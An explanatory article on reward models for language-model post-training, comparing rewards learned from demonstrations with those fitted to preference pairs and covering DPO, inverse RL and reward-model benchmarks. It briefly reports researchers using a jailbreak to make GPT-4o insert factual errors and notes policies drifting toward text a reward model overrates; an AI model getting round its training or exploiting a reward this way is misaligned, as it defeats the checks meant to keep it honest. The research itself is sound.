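# Learning Reward Models from Demonstrations Compared with Preference Pairs

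## Demonstrations, preference pairs and reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to train language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving advice on sleeping better. They usually fit the reward model to preference pairs, which are pairs of responses where someone has marked the better one. Some researchers fit it to demonstrations alone, which are single good responses with no comparison attached, and then measure how well the resulting reward ranks the responses people prefer above the ones they reject.

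Language models need this kind of data because they first learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and at that stage they continue text but do not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, went on to mention the governor of Florida, and then produced a run of encyclopedia fragments about the calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

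### One prompt, two kinds of data

One of Lambert's example prompts is "How can I improve my sleep quality?" A demonstration pairs this prompt with one response for the model to imitate, such as "Get up at the same hour every day, weekends included, stop drinking coffee at noon, and keep the bedroom dark." The writer may be a hired labeller or a stronger language model.

A learner can infer from this that someone who was trying to answer well wrote these words. From thousands of demonstrations it can learn a lot about tone, length, format and what content belongs in an answer. But the demonstration contains no information about any other response, whether a vague one, one that recommends a double dose of sleeping pills, or one better than the labeller's own. It also doesn't show which of its features matter, so nothing in it marks the advice about coffee as more important than the choice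 of the word "noon".

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one is the answer above and the other is "Sleep is very important for your health. Try to relax more and get plenty of rest." A labeller marks the specific answer as better, so it becomes the chosen response and the vague one becomes the rejected response. The pair shows the learner which way to improve and gives it an example of what to avoid. Lambert counts having such negative examples among the main differences between preference training and imitation.

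The pair also leaves out information. The specific answer is also the longer one, and a single pair does not show which difference moved the labeller. It does not record how much better the chosen response is, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes as a general weakness of pairwise data. Nor does it show that the chosen response is good, since a labeller given two poor answers still has to pick one.

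### Policies and supervised fine-tuning

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and π(y|x) for the probability that the model produces y when given x. The model generates one token at a time, so this probability is a product over the tokens of the response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

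where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the j-th. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are minute, which is why researchers work with logarithms, where the product becomes a sum.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model to make the demonstrated responses more probable. Its objective, over a set D of demonstrations, is

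$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, point out that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same solution as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, SFT can therefore at best reproduce the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes.

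The objective has terms only for the demonstrated responses. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of these responses lowers the total probability of all the others, but which ones become less likely depends on how the network generalises. The vague answer about sleep could even become more likely, since it shares the demonstration's topic and tone.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

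A reward model r(x, y) is typically a language model with a different last layer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took a model that had already gone through SFT, removed the layer that produces token probabilities, and trained what remained to output one number for a prompt and response. The remaining problem is to get from "this one is better" to a number, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

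$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If the specific answer about sleep scores 1 point more than the vague one, the probability that a labeller prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A difference of 3 points gives 95%.

Training picks the rewards under which the labellers' actual choices are most probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

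$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred item scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The gradient that pushes the two scores apart has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the recorded preference, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further influence.

The 73% describes one person's choice. Two labellers who each chose independently at those odds would agree on only 61% of pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among their labellers, which would imply a reward difference of about 1.6 if every pair had the same difference. Human preference data are this noisy, and the noise carries over to a reward fitted to them.

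The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores does not change it. If advice on the sleep question scores 4 and a poem written for another prompt scores 2, the advice is not necessarily better than the poem. These reward models rank responses to the same prompt, so tests of how well they separate chosen from rejected responses compare scores within a prompt.

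### The regularised optimum and the implicit reward

Once there is a reward, developers train the policy to produce responses that score highly. Left to itself this training drifts towards odd text on which the reward model happens to give high scores, because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT:

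$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The constant β sets the price of departing from the reference. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

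Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and a smaller β makes the reward count for more. Suppose the reference model gives the specific answer about sleep a probability of 0.001 and the vague one 0.004 (both far too high for real text), and the specific answer scores 1 point more. With β = 1, the ratio of the specific answer's probability to the vague one's rises from 0.25 to 0.68, so the vague answer is still more likely. With β = 0.5, the ratio rises to 1.85, so the specific answer becomes more likely.

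Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_r, so π_r maximizes the objective.

Z(x) is practically impossible to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. It measures how much more probable a response has become relative to the reference, so a less probable response can have a higher implicit reward. Suppose training raises the probability of the specific answer from 0.001 to 0.004 and that of the vague answer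 from 0.004 to 0.006. The vague answer is still more probable, but with β = 1 its implicit reward is 0.41, while the specific answer's is 1.39.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues substituted the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trained the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula for the implicit reward applies whatever data the policy was trained on, so one can also compute it for a model that has seen only demonstrations, using the model before that training as the reference. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the calculation always returns a reward, but one has to check against labelled pairs whether that reward agrees with human preferences.

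### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour was optimal or close to it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards are compatible with a given way of acting and found that there are a great many, a difficulty the field still faces. Even a reward of zero for everything is compatible, since it makes no behaviour better than any other. They proposed choosing, among the compatible rewards, one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the ambiguity persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more observation alone does not remove it.

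In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assumed that a person takes a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, rather than always behaving perfectly. Slightly worse paths are then only somewhat less likely than good ones. They looked for the reward that made the observed paths most probable, using data from 25 taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in twelve weeks. The fitting procedure compares the drivers' routes with those the current reward would generate, then raises the reward of features, such as motorway miles or right turns, that the drivers' routes contain more of. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under the learned reward shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone.

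The mathematics of the driving example also applies to language, with a response as a path whose steps are tokens. The formula of Ziebart and colleagues is the regularised optimum above with β = 1 and a reference that gives all paths equal probability. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, also count reward modelling from preference pairs as IRL, because it infers a hidden objective from what people do. In the older, narrower sense, IRL uses only demonstrated behaviour as evidence.

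### Where comparisons enter training

In their work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the training sequence that became standard. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to those pairs. The reward model learned which responses were better only from these rankings, and the team used the demonstrations only to shift its scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. Finally, without further human labels, the team used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's scores on 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty to keep it near the fine-tuned model.

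Developers now repeat the sequence as new preference data come in, and many use DPO, which merges reward modelling and policy training into one step. They have also added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training that starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference tuning and then this kind of reinforcement learning.

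The ratio of demonstrations to preference pairs has also changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 preference pairs, or fourteen demonstrations per pair. People did not label most of those pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 data have a chosen response from Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model from the same family about fifty times smaller. The larger model's response was assumed to be better, without anyone comparing the two texts.

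If a pair can be useful without anyone having judged it, the special status of human comparisons is less obvious than the InstructGPT sequence made it seem. Li and colleagues ask whether the demonstrations that developers already collect for supervised fine-tuning can serve the same purpose as preference pairs in reward modelling. Developers routinely build an explicit or implicit reward from preference data but typically build none from demonstrations, although a person who writes a good answer also reveals something about what people want.

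## How separation between preferred and rejected responses is measured

To test whether a reward model matches human preferences, researchers score both responses in held-out preference pairs and measure how often the preferred response scores higher, and by how much. They can choose from several metrics, and the same model can do well on one and poorly on another. The result also depends on where the pairs came from, which matters a lot for rewards learned from demonstrations.

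### Log probabilities and implicit rewards

A model that has only gone through SFT does not output a reward, but it does give every response a probability. The simplest measure is the log-probability gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

A positive gap means the model is more likely to generate the chosen response than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs with a zero or positive gap. They consider it more useful in practice than implicit reward accuracy, because people sample from the model itself, not from its ratio to a reference model.

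The drawback is length. Because token probabilities multiply, a long response usually has a lower log probability than a short one whatever its quality, and chosen responses tend to be the longer ones. Dividing by the number of tokens |y| removes most of this effect:

$$\Delta_{\text{token}} = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Dividing a response's log probability by its length in tokens can move a model's ranking accuracy from below chance to above it. When Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-DPO, a chat model trained with DPO, on pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, it ranked 42% correctly by raw log probability and 54% by log probability per token. But nobody knows how to sample from the length-corrected probabilities, so the per-token gap does not describe what the model will generate. The per-token measure also favours long responses padded with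 predictable phrases, because those phrases raise the average.

The implicit-reward gap compares the trained model with its reference:

$$\Delta_{\text{implicit}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Much of the length effect cancels because a long response also has a low probability under the reference model. But the response with the higher implicit reward may still be the less probable one, as in the earlier example about sleep.

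Suppose people chose response A over response B, and the two models give them these log probabilities:

| | Tokens | Trained model, per token | Trained model, total | Reference, per token | Reference, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 50 | −1.0 | −50 | −1.1 | −55 |
| B (rejected) | 30 | −1.2 | −36 | −1.2 | −36 |

The raw gap is −50 + 36 = −14, so the trained model is about 1.2 million times more likely to write B than A. The per-token gap is −1.0 + 1.2 = +0.2, in favour of A. Training raised the log probability of A by 5 and left B where it was, so the implicit-reward gap is +5β, also in favour of A. The raw gap is negative because the reference started with a gap of −19 and training made up only 5 of it. In general,

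$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{implicit}}}{\beta} + \Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the raw gap under the reference.

The choice of reference can reverse the sign of the implicit-reward gap. If the reference had given each of A's tokens a log-probability of −0.9, A's total would have been −45 and the implicit-reward gap −5β, with the trained model unchanged. Some developers release a chat model without its reference. For these models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set the reference probability of every response to 1. The implicit-reward gap is then just the raw gap multiplied by β, so the length problem returns.

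Li and colleagues used the raw gap to compare SFT with their own method on test pairs from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgements on assistant replies. The raw gap measures their fine-tuned policy, not the reward model they trained alongside it. By the formula above, the raw gap of a policy that is optimal for a reward equals the reference's raw gap plus the reward gap divided by β. The raw gap can therefore be negative even when the reward is good, or positive when it is poor.

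An explicit reward model is simpler to test, since it returns one number per response and the gap is r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). But the unit is arbitrary. Doubling every score doubles the gap without changing any ranking, so an average gap of 2 from one reward model is not necessarily better than an average gap of 1 from another.

### Pairwise accuracy and AUC

Averages of gaps have a further problem, which is that a few pairs can dominate them. If nine pairs have a gap of −2 and a tenth has a gap of +30, the average is +1.2, although the score ranked only one pair in ten correctly. Most papers therefore report pairwise accuracy:

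$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, and accuracy can be compared directly between rewards with different units. However, a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. A correct ranking also doesn't show which qualities the reward model has learned to detect, so Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built separate tests for six of them, including correctness and verbosity, in *Probing Preference Representations*.

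The area under the ROC curve (AUC) looks similar. It needs a set of positive examples and a set of negative ones, and it equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(r(y^+) > r(y^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(y^+) = r(y^-)\big)$$

An AUC of 50% is also chance and 100% is perfect, but the two responses being compared may belong to different prompts, and reward scores are not comparable between prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 4 to a correct answer and 3 to an incorrect one on one question, and 1 and 0 on a second. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but its AUC is 75% because the incorrect answer to the first question scores higher than the correct answer to the second. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rescaling the scores for each prompt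 to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them, which would raise the AUC in this example to 100%.

One can also compute an AUC for a discriminator, with demonstrations as the positives and policy samples as the negatives. This measures how well the discriminator separates responses by source. If the demonstrators typed straight quotation marks and the policy produced curly ones, a discriminator based only on that difference would have an AUC of 100% as long as every response contained a quotation, but it would be useless for ranking two policy samples. It might also match human preferences poorly on pairs of a demonstration and a policy sample. If people preferred the demonstration in 60% of those pairs, a discriminator that always scored the demonstration higher would match their preferences 60% of the time.

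The AUC also falls as the policy's responses improve, and no discriminator can exceed 50% once the policy imitates the demonstrations perfectly. An AUC of 95% for a discriminator therefore can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 65% for a preference-trained reward, and the higher number is not a reason to prefer the discriminator.

### Choosing among many samples

Reward models often have to pick the best of several responses from one model, which one can test directly. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, $y^* = \arg\max_{i \le N} r(x, y_i)$. A judge then compares it with a baseline response $y_0$, and the win rate is

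$$W_N = P(y^* \succ y_0 \mid x)$$

averaged over prompts. When the baseline is one more sample from the same model, a reward that scores at random wins half the time. A reward that agreed completely with a consistent judge would win N/(N+1) of the time, since the baseline is the judge's favourite among the N+1 responses only once in N+1 cases. That is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16, so win rates with different N are not comparable.

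Best-of-N selection depends on which response the reward model scores highest, and pairwise accuracy barely isolates this. A reward model may order most pairs correctly and still give a very high score to a rare kind of bad response. This seldom matters with two samples, but with 32, such a response is much more likely to be among them and will then be selected. Frick and colleagues therefore plot the quality of the selected response for every N from 1 to 32 and check whether it starts to fall as N increases.

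Some evaluations use tasks where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. This removes the need for a judge, but the results still depend on the model that generates the samples. If a model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, four samples contain at least one correct answer 76% of the time, so the best possible selection scores 76% and a random one 30%. If the model is right 95% of the time, selection can barely improve the score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparatively weak model to generate 16 candidates per prompt because stronger ones produced too many correct answers to tell the reward models apart.

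For open-ended prompts somebody has to judge. Chen and colleagues describe human win rate as the gold standard but a costly one, and they warn that the language models which often stand in for people have biases of their own. Another substitute is a gold reward model $r_{\text{gold}}$, with the result reported as an average score:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[r_{\text{gold}}(x,y)\big]$$

where y is either the selected response or a sample from a policy after training. Li and colleagues evaluated their fine-tuned models partly in this way, with a separate reward model. The method is cheap and picks up small changes, but the score has no natural unit, and it is only as good as the gold model's agreement with people. It may also be unfair in the comparison at issue here. Gold models usually come from preference pairs, so they can have blind spots in common with the preference-trained reward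 under test. If both overrate long answers, selecting with one will raise the score under the other even where human readers see no improvement.

### Pairs from one source and from two

Many test pairs are built with the same shortcut as the Qwen pairs in the Olmo 3 training data, taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. These pairs are easier to rank than they look because the two models can differ in length and formatting. If the strong model typically writes 400 tokens with headings and the weak one writes 100 tokens without them, scoring responses by token count will rank nearly every pair correctly.

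When two responses are sampled from the same model, their lengths, formats and phrasing come from the same distribution. These features can then predict the label only if the labellers cared about them, and the reward has to depend on something that makes one response better than the other. That difference can be small. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

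This shortcut is a particular risk when the reward is a discriminator, because a discriminator is trained to recognise where a response came from. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) includes 447 mathematics problems in which the chosen solution is a reference answer written by a person and the rejected one is a model's failed attempt. A discriminator trained on human demonstrations could score well on these problems by detecting human prose, without evaluating the mathematics.

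Malik and colleagues have evidence that mixing sources is not always a problem. On questions testing factual accuracy, they compared taking all the responses to a prompt from one model with taking them from several, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Reward models' scores under the various set-ups correlated above 0.85. But the researchers drew at random from separate pools of accurate and inaccurate responses, so the same model could supply a right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the next. Mixing sources probably causes problems when the source predicts the label, which their design largely avoids.

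The same experiments showed a different shortcut. Reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made unprompted than with errors that a hidden instruction told them to make, so tests with planted mistakes can overstate a reward model's ability. When the team scored eight models' responses to 977 prompts, reward models ranked text from their own base language model slightly higher than other reward models did. This bias can raise or lower the measured accuracy when the preferred and rejected responses come from different sources.

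### Sampling error and disagreement between labellers

An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval of roughly two standard errors on either side. For 60% on 400 pairs the standard error is 2.4 points, so the result is 60 ± 5 points. That is enough to rule out guessing, but the true figure could be 56% or 64%. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs. The smallest subset of RewardBench has 28 pairs, where 60% would come with an interval of ± 18 points.

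A comparison between two rewards is somewhat more precise when both are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 400 pairs, with one right on 48 of those and the other on 32. The difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval of about ± 4.4, so it could still be due to chance. Treating the results as coming from separate sets of pairs would widen the interval to nearly ± 7.

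Disagreement between labellers limits the accuracy a reward model can reach, however large the test set is. If 73% of labellers would pick one response, a model that predicts that response will match a single labeller's choice 73% of the time, and no model can do better. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on older human preference test sets at between 60% and 70%. An accuracy of 65% may therefore be close to the maximum on single human votes, but on pairs with a verified right answer it means the model gets about a third of them wrong.

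### The main benchmarks

**RewardBench** consists of 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, so chance is 50%. Lambert and colleagues assembled it mostly from existing evaluation sets:

- Chat (358 pairs) contrasts good and bad answers to open-ended requests. Many pairs set a strong model against a much weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B.
- Chat Hard (456) includes rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different request.
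- Safety (740) covers dangerous requests, where the refusal is the chosen response, and harmless ones with alarming words in them, where the refusal is the rejected response.
- Reasoning (1,431) combines the human-against-model mathematics with 984 pairs of working and faulty code, which often differ by one or two tokens.

The benchmark also includes about 17,000 pairs from older human preference sets, weighted half as much as each of the other categories. The overall score therefore averages results on pairs labeled by human votes with results on pairs that have a checkable answer, so the scores for individual categories are more informative.

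**RM-Bench** varies the source of its responses less, because Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses for most prompts. For chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. Safety is a partial exception, because a different, uncensored model wrote the harmful responses to 284 of the 441 safety prompts. The original paper gives two counts of chat prompts, 129 in its table of statistics and 183 in its text. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports a total of 1,330 prompts for the benchmark, which is consistent with 129 chat prompts, not 183.

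Each response is written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" comparisons the chosen response has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the rejected response is more elaborate. Random guessing would get 50% on each type. A score that measured only elaborateness would get 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, so its average would also be about 50%.

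Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The human part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The answers come from 20 models, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. Excluding ties, the sampling error on the whole set is about 1 point, but disagreement between voters limits the attainable accuracy.

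The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from a single model. The team generally dropped prompts where the model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. It measured best-of-N performance, AUC and accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, where chance is 50%. Since both answers come from the same model, style gives little help in telling them apart. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which presumably scores by length, got 46% on average and 31% on coding.

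**RewardBench 2** replaces pairs with sets of four responses, one of which is correct, so random guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, to make it less likely that reward models had been trained on them. The categories are factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). "Focus" tests whether a response addresses the prompt. For instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so that the response that obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" does not also differ from the others in writing quality.

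The ties category is scored differently because its prompts have many correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the correct answers closer in score to each other than to the incorrect ones. This category is the only part of the four benchmarks' main scores that counts the size of a gap as well as its sign.

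Accuracy on sets of four cannot be converted into pairwise accuracy. A reward that ranks the correct response above 75% of the incorrect ones could rank it first in anywhere from 25% to 75% of the sets. The figure is 75% if all three incorrect responses rank above the correct one in every set where it isn't first, and 25% if exactly one does. A score of 60% on RewardBench 2 is therefore a much stronger result than 60% on RewardBench, even before allowing for the harder prompts.

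## The case for learning a reward from demonstrations alone

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats both demonstrations and comparison labels as human choices, and describes them with models earlier used to study things like how people choose transport in cities. A labeller comparing a pair chooses between two responses, while the writer of a demonstration chooses among all possible responses, and the chance of picking a particular one grows exponentially with its reward. On this view, demonstrations are evidence about what people want, and SFT wastes some of that evidence because it copies the choices without estimating the reward behind them.

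Li and colleagues developed this argument into a training method. They claim that a reward learned only from demonstrations can distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, and that a policy trained with it outperforms one trained with SFT on the same data.

Learning a reward from demonstrations alone is difficult because a demonstration comes with nothing to compare it to. Li and colleagues create a comparison by having the model being trained answer the same prompt, which takes computing time but no labelling. This method suits language particularly well. Sun and van der Schaar explain that a learner that has only recorded behaviour and doesn't know how its environment responds cannot explore what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently. A language model can explore those alternatives because choosing a token just adds it to the text.

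Li and colleagues also point to experience in robotics and games, where IRL often beats plain imitation by a large margin. A learner that only imitates can make a small mistake, end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, and then make worse mistakes. This argument is weaker for language models. Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite a more recent result that imitation does not get worse on longer tasks if training minimises the SFT loss exactly. Training a neural network never achieves that, and they know of no study of how much the remaining error matters.

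### Choosing a reward by its best policy

The method of Li and colleagues has two levels. The lower level takes a reward and finds the policy that is optimal for it, with the usual KL penalty. The upper level chooses the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable. Write θ for the adjustable parameters of the reward, y for a demonstrated response and ỹ for a policy sample:

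$$\max_{\theta}\; \ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first line is the SFT objective, except that the policy can change only through the reward. This method adds a reference model to maximum-likelihood IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes.

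Solving one optimisation problem inside another would be very expensive for a language model, but the lower level has the exact solution given earlier. Substituting it into the first line gives

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\theta(x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The first term rewards a high score for the demonstration. The second grows when the score of any response rises, so adding the same amount to every score gains nothing. Nobody can compute Z directly, but β log Z is also the highest value that any policy can reach on the KL-penalised objective. Replacing log Z with that maximum, and turning the maximum into a minimum because of the minus sign, gives the minimax form:

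$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Training adjusts the reward to score demonstrations above policy samples, and adjusts the policy to produce samples that score well without moving far from the reference. The gradient for the reward is simple:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y) - \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big]$$

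Each training step raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers that of a policy sample, just as training on preference pairs raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss stops changing the rewards once the reward model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, whereas training on demonstrations stops changing them when the policy matches the demonstrations.

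Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and one feature of an answer about sleep is whether it gives a specific time. If 80% of demonstrations give one and 30% of policy samples do, the gradient for that weight is (0.8 − 0.3)/β, so the weight goes up. The policy then gives specific times more often, and the weight settles once 80% of the policy's answers include one. If all the demonstrations and samples are in English, the weight for English doesn't change.

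Comparing demonstrations with the model's own responses partly answers the complaint that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter. The comparison picks out the features that the model does not yet produce often enough. Li and colleagues believe this is the main reason their method can separate chosen from rejected responses. But the gradient also raises the reward for any harmless habit that the demonstrators have and the model lacks.

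### An example with three responses

To show how the solution differs from SFT, Li and colleagues consider a prompt with only three possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, the only demonstration is the third response, and rewards must lie between 0 and R. SFT moves all the probability to the third response. IRL gives that response the highest allowed reward, R, and gives the other two 0, which leads to the policy

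$$\pi(y_1) = \pi(y_2) = \frac{1}{2+e^{R/\beta}}, \qquad \pi(y_3) = \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

(The table in the paper prints 2 instead of 1 in the first numerator, which must be a mistake, since the three probabilities would then sum to more than one.) With R/β = 2, the results are:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ (demonstrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 1 |
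| IRL | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues see an advantage in IRL leaving some probability on the two unseen responses, because a pretrained model already contains useful information that fine-tuning should preserve. But IRL does this only because the reward is limited. At R/β = 5, the third response already has a probability of 0.99, and without a limit the solution approaches that of SFT.

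The learned reward is also the same for the two unseen responses. Most preference tests compare two responses, neither of which was in the training data, so a demonstration-only reward can pass them only if the network generalises from the demonstrations to similar text. The three-response example deliberately excludes generalisation, and only experiments can show how well the network does it.

### Learning an explicit reward

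Li and colleagues propose two algorithms. Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) trains a separate reward model and alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy:

1. Take a batch of prompts with their demonstrations, and have the current policy write one response to each prompt.
2. Update the reward model K times. Each update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's responses.
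3. Train the policy on the new reward by reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty.
4. Repeat the whole cycle T times, with new responses from the updated policy each time.

Frequent sampling is slow, and Li and colleagues ran the cycle only once in their experiments, training the reward model on the whole dataset and then training the policy. The only model responses used to train the reward model therefore came from the starting policy, and the reward model was not updated after the policy changed. Such a reward model is close to a discriminator between demonstrations and the starting model's text, and it can learn the same shortcuts as a discriminator.

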